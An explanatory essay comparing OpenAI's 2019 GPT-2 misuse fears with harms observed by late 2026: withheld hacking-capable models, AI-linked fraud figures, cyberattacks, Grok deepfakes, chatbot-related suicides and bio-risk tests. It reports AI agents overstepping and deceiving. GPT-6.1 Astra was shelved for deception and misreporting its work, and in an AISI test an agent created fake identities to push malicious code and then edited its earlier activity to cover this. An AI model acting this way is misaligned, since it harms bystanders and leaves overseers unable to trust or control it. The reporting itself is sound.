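In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain important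 software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* called it the first major language model since GPT-2 whose developer had delayed its release for fear that it would disrupt society.

Journalists soon compared the two. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalled that much of the industry had been dismissive in 2019, but argued that this time there was real evidence. The software's maintainers could check each reported flaw, and had already fixed the ones Anthropic described. In 2019 OpenAI could show that GPT-2 wrote well, but had no comparable proof that the writing would hurt anyone. Although Anthropic also stood to gain from a model that sounded formidable, as critics had said of OpenAI and GPT-2, the flaws were real.

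| Model | Who or what might do the harm | Evidence when the developer decided | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | People mass-producing false and abusive text | Samples of the model's writing | Released it in steps over nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | People breaking into computers | Thousands of flaws, some already fixed | Gave access to about 50 organisations |
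| Astra, August 2026 | People breaking into computers, or the model itself | Internal tests that could not rule out the Critical level | Paused some work and delayed the release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model, while working for an honest user | Worse results than its predecessor in two tests | Cancelled the release |

A delay was also more useful in 2026 than in 2019, because attackers can no longer use a flaw once a maintainer has fixed it and users have installed the update, however good the attackers' model is. OpenAI's 2019 delay gave researchers time to work on detectors and readers time to get used to machine text, but no update could protect readers the way one protects software. In both cases the developer expected others to catch up. Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread, and OpenAI reported comparable concerns about Astra only four months later.

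OpenAI had a better argument for caution in one respect, because releasing GPT-2 meant publishing its parameters, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Anthropic and OpenAI now run their strongest models on their own servers, so they can restrict access after a release or release a limited version. Claude Fable 5 is a limited version of this kind. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, it is the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, except that it does not answer prompts about security, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities into another, and gives weaker help with building advanced AI. Propaganda is not among these restrictions, which show what Anthropic considered most dangerous in 2026.

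With Astra, OpenAI worried about its own model as well as hackers. Other OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI took a week to learn of the break-in, then paused new training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, because its models were reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it wrote them. None of the changes Axios described concerned persuasion. The day before the Axios article, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputed (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

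OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but never did. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

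Hardly anyone discussed this kind of deception in connection with GPT-2, which had no tasks to misreport. The decision also cost OpenAI more than withholding GPT-2 had. In 2019, OpenAI was a non-profit holding back a research model that it did not sell, so critics could easily dismiss its caution as a bid for publicity. In 2026, it gave up a commercial product a few weeks before the planned launch, while its competitors kept releasing theirs.

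## The 2019 fears compared with later harms

All four of the misuses that OpenAI listed in February 2019 have since happened. False news got most of the attention that year, but fraud has caused the most measured damage. Other harms, including AI-assisted hacking and sexual deepfakes, are now at least as well documented, though hardly anyone connected them with GPT-2.

### False news and faked posts

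Machine-written news is common, both on sites that seem to exist for advertising revenue and in propaganda. But most of the propaganda that investigators have traced had few readers, and nobody has shown that it changed an election.

Some of the clearest damage was small and accidental. On 31 October 2024, thousands of people gathered in central Dublin for a Halloween parade that did not exist. They had read about it on a Pakistan-based website that used AI to help write event listings and ranked high in search results. The owner apologised and called it a mistake, so this was misinformation rather than disinformation.

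A false story can do much more harm at a tense moment. In July 2024, after a teenager killed three girls in Southport, England, a false claim that he was a Muslim asylum seeker helped set off riots in many English towns. No evidence suggests that the people who spread the claim needed a language model, and using one to reword it a thousand times might have added little.

Faked posts, too, are plentiful but have mostly gone unread unless the operator already had an audience. The effect of abusive posts is harder to judge, because nobody has measured how many people machine-written abuse has driven out of a conversation.

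### Impersonation, spam and phishing

Fraud is easier to count because some victims report it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. There are no earlier totals for comparison because this was the first IC3 annual report with a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

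| Type of crime, US complaints in 2025 | All losses | Losses where the complaint mentioned AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
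| All types, including others | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, a fraudster typically poses as a company's boss or supplier and asks an employee to send money. This is close to what OpenAI meant by impersonating others online. Losses averaged about $224,000 in the 135 complaints that mentioned AI and $123,000 in all complaints of this type. With so few AI cases, a handful of large losses could explain the difference.

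The totals could be too low or too high. Someone who gets a fluent email usually cannot tell that a model wrote it, and the FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI was involved. But a fraud might have succeeded without AI even if the complaint mentions it, and some victims may have mentioned AI only because the fraudster was selling a fake AI trading program. The totals also cover cloned voices and fake videos of celebrities, which GPT-2 could not have made.

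Phishing does not seem to have surged. The FBI received about 193,000 complaints of phishing and spoofing in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025. Over the same period, reported losses roughly tripled, from $70 million to $216 million. Brundage and colleagues argued in 2018 that automation would make tailored attacks almost as easy as generic ones, and a similar number of more damaging attacks roughly fits that prediction. But complaints that mentioned AI accounted for less than 5% of the 2025 losses, so this is at best weak support.

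A 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues gives better support. They had language models gather public information about volunteers and write each one a tailored email. Of the people who got these emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. Only 12% did so for a generic email. There were just 101 volunteers, but the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to explain by chance.

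In February 2026, OpenAI described how two groups of scammers, both probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT. One advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men who were interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Men who clicked on the advertisement reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent them to Telegram. There, staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for increasingly expensive "missions". When a victim had paid as much as he could, the scammers blocked him. OpenAI thought this group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT.

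The other group offered to recover money that people had already lost to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms, impersonated real lawyers and used ChatGPT to make fake bar association membership cards. One connected website imitated the FBI's complaint centre. They used ChatGPT most often for translation, which let them pass as American lawyers in private messages.

Scammers have to reach people too, and OpenAI thought paid advertisements were a key reason the dating scam found victims. But scammers need far fewer responses than propagandists do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one message in 10,000 succeeds. A propagandist would change one mind for every 10,000 messages, while a scammer who takes $5,000 from each victim would earn an average of 50 cents per message, far more than a message costs to generate.

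Impersonators have also tried to deceive a few carefully chosen people. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that somebody had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style. The impostor had contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. Officials said the attempts had failed.

OpenAI was right about impersonation and phishing, which have done more measurable damage than the false articles and posts it also warned about. But complaints that mention AI make up a small part of reported fraud.

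### Cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers took software that security professionals had built to test their own defences and ran it with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The resulting agents cost little to run and search for weaknesses faster and more thoroughly than a person would.

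The NCSC gave no number of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear. It found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. For now the agents are fairly easy to detect, because they make so many attempts. AI has mainly made an existing activity faster and cheaper, much as language models did for propagandists.

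This harm was observed soon after it was forecast. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC's head expected a surge in incidents. Companies were then fixing record numbers of flaws, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a matching rate. The announcement three weeks later established that AI-assisted attacks were rising, but not that the full predicted surge had arrived.

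### Sexual deepfakes and harm to chatbot users

At the end of December 2025, many X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not examine users' requests, so it could not say how many of the images showed real people who had not consented.

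Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. By mid-January X had restricted the feature. No case of machine-written propaganda has led to such a quick response, probably because identifiable people could see and describe the harm Grok had caused them.

Chatbots may also have contributed to some users' deaths. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more lawsuits against the company followed in November, four of them over suicides.

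OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to about 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some, so this is not an estimate of how many people ChatGPT harmed. But with this many people at risk, a lot can depend on a single company's choices about how its model answers.

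### Biological weapons

No publicly known biological attack has involved help from a language model, so the evidence comes from tests. In April 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists correctly answered 22% of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%.

Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of those with language models and 7% of those without completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models available in late 2026 are far more capable, so the trial is weak evidence of how much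 they could help a novice.

The worry about engineered epidemics depends much more on how bad one could be than on what has happened, because a single one could kill more people than all the other harms discussed here combined. For the 2019 fears, by contrast, researchers have had seven years of actual misuse to examine.

### A model that made its own fake accounts

In July 2026 a language model made fake accounts to pressure a real person, although nobody had asked it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether agents could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 attempts, the agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI identified. These occurred in nine of its 43 attempts, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK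 AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then urged one of them to approve the code under several false identities it had created. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. After further investigation, AISI (2026) reported in October that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

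The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. But the agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. The agent exceeded its task, but nobody had explicitly told it not to deceive anyone.

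In its 2019 list, OpenAI assumed that a person would decide to impersonate others and use a model to do it. This time the model chose impersonation to finish an unrelated task. It also used much the same tactic as an imagined AI swarm, but it had to convince only one maintainer. AISI noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

### The harms side by side

| Harm | Who is hurt | How badly so far | Observed or forecast | Can it be undone? | Does it need an audience? |
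|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news | Readers and the wider public | Little measured damage | Articles observed; large-scale damage forecast | Partly, through corrections | Yes, usually many people who believe it |
| Faked and abusive posts | People in a debate; targets of abuse | Mostly uncounted | Posts observed; damage mostly claimed | Sometimes | Faked support does; abuse needs only its target |
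| Impersonation, spam and phishing | Individuals and companies | Most of $893 million in US complaints that mentioned AI, 2025 | Observed | Sometimes, if a bank stops the payment in time | One person who believes it |
| Cyberattacks | Organisations and their customers | Incidents in several sectors; no total | Observed | Systems usually; stolen data no | No |
| Sexual deepfakes | Mostly women and girls | Humiliation and fear, on a large scale | Observed | No, because copies survive | Viewers can make it worse, but nobody has to believe it |
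| Harm to chatbot users | Users, especially those in distress | Deaths, in the worst cases | Deaths observed; the chatbot's role disputed | Deaths cannot | No, only the user |
| Help with biological weapons | Potentially anyone | None known | Forecast, from tests | No | No |
| Models exceeding their instructions | Bystanders and the model's users | No real-world harm found in AISI's test | Behaviour observed; severe harm forecast | Depends on what the model does | Only if the model has to deceive someone |

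The last column helps explain why false text has done less visible damage than people feared. A false post has no effect unless somebody sees it, believes it and acts differently as a result, and most readers either don't believe it or don't act on it. Suppose 300 people see a post, one in 100 believes it, and one in ten of those acts on it. On average the post changes 0.3 actions, so the operator needs more than three such posts to change one action. A language model makes posts cheaper to produce but does not increase the number of people who see each one.

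A computer break-in, unlike misinformation, can do harm without persuading anyone. If an AI agent finds a forgotten password, the attacker can log in and copy the files, even if nobody ever hears about it. So making such weaknesses easier to find leads to harm more directly than making misinformation easier to write.

Harms differ in how many people must see the material and whether they must be fooled. Fraud works only if someone believes the message, but a single believer can lose their life savings. A sexual deepfake can harm a woman even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

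Misinformation needs an audience to do harm, but a false story that reaches millions at a critical moment can hurt more people than a computer break-in at a small company. The harms also overlap, since many break-ins begin with a message that tricks an employee, and better writing makes such messages more convincing.

### Harm to public trust

A comparison of observed harms is likely to miss people who slowly stop believing anything they read online, because they have no crime to report, whereas fraud victims usually find out that their money has gone. Schroeder and colleagues, who warned about AI swarms, thought this loss of trust could be among the worst effects of machine-written posts. This is a fair objection to relying on observed harms, and researchers can test parts of it.

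Surveys by the polling company Gallup and the Reuters Institute don't show trust in the media falling faster after ChatGPT arrived, as they should if machine text were rapidly destroying that trust. Gallup found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 41% in 2019 to 34% in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and then to 28% in 2025. In the Reuters Institute's surveys, which cover dozens of countries, overall trust in news stayed at 40% in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

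These surveys are evidence against a sudden collapse in trust, at least up to 2025, but they cannot rule out a slow effect of a percentage point or two. They also measured trust in news organisations, while bots might do more to make people doubt strangers in online discussions.

Experiments suggest that the mechanism is real. Sacha Altay, one of the 2023 sceptics, later found with other colleagues that people who saw a higher proportion of false headlines came to trust the news less. This could happen even if they recognised that the headlines were false. Most people see little false news outside experiments, so the effect on them is probably smaller.

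Politicians can also take advantage of the public's suspicion. This harm can occur without any machine-written posts, as long as people know how easily things can be faked. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 Americans reports of political scandals. Politicians who dismissed a written report as misinformation kept more support than those who did not respond, but this did not work when people had seen a video.

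Lost trust is a good reason to take the 2019 fears seriously, but a weaker reason to rank them above the later harms, because cloned voices, fake images and chatbots' own mistakes can create the same distrust. A platform could measure how much fake accounts contribute to it by hiding suspected bots from a random half of its users, then asking both halves months later how much they trust what other people post.
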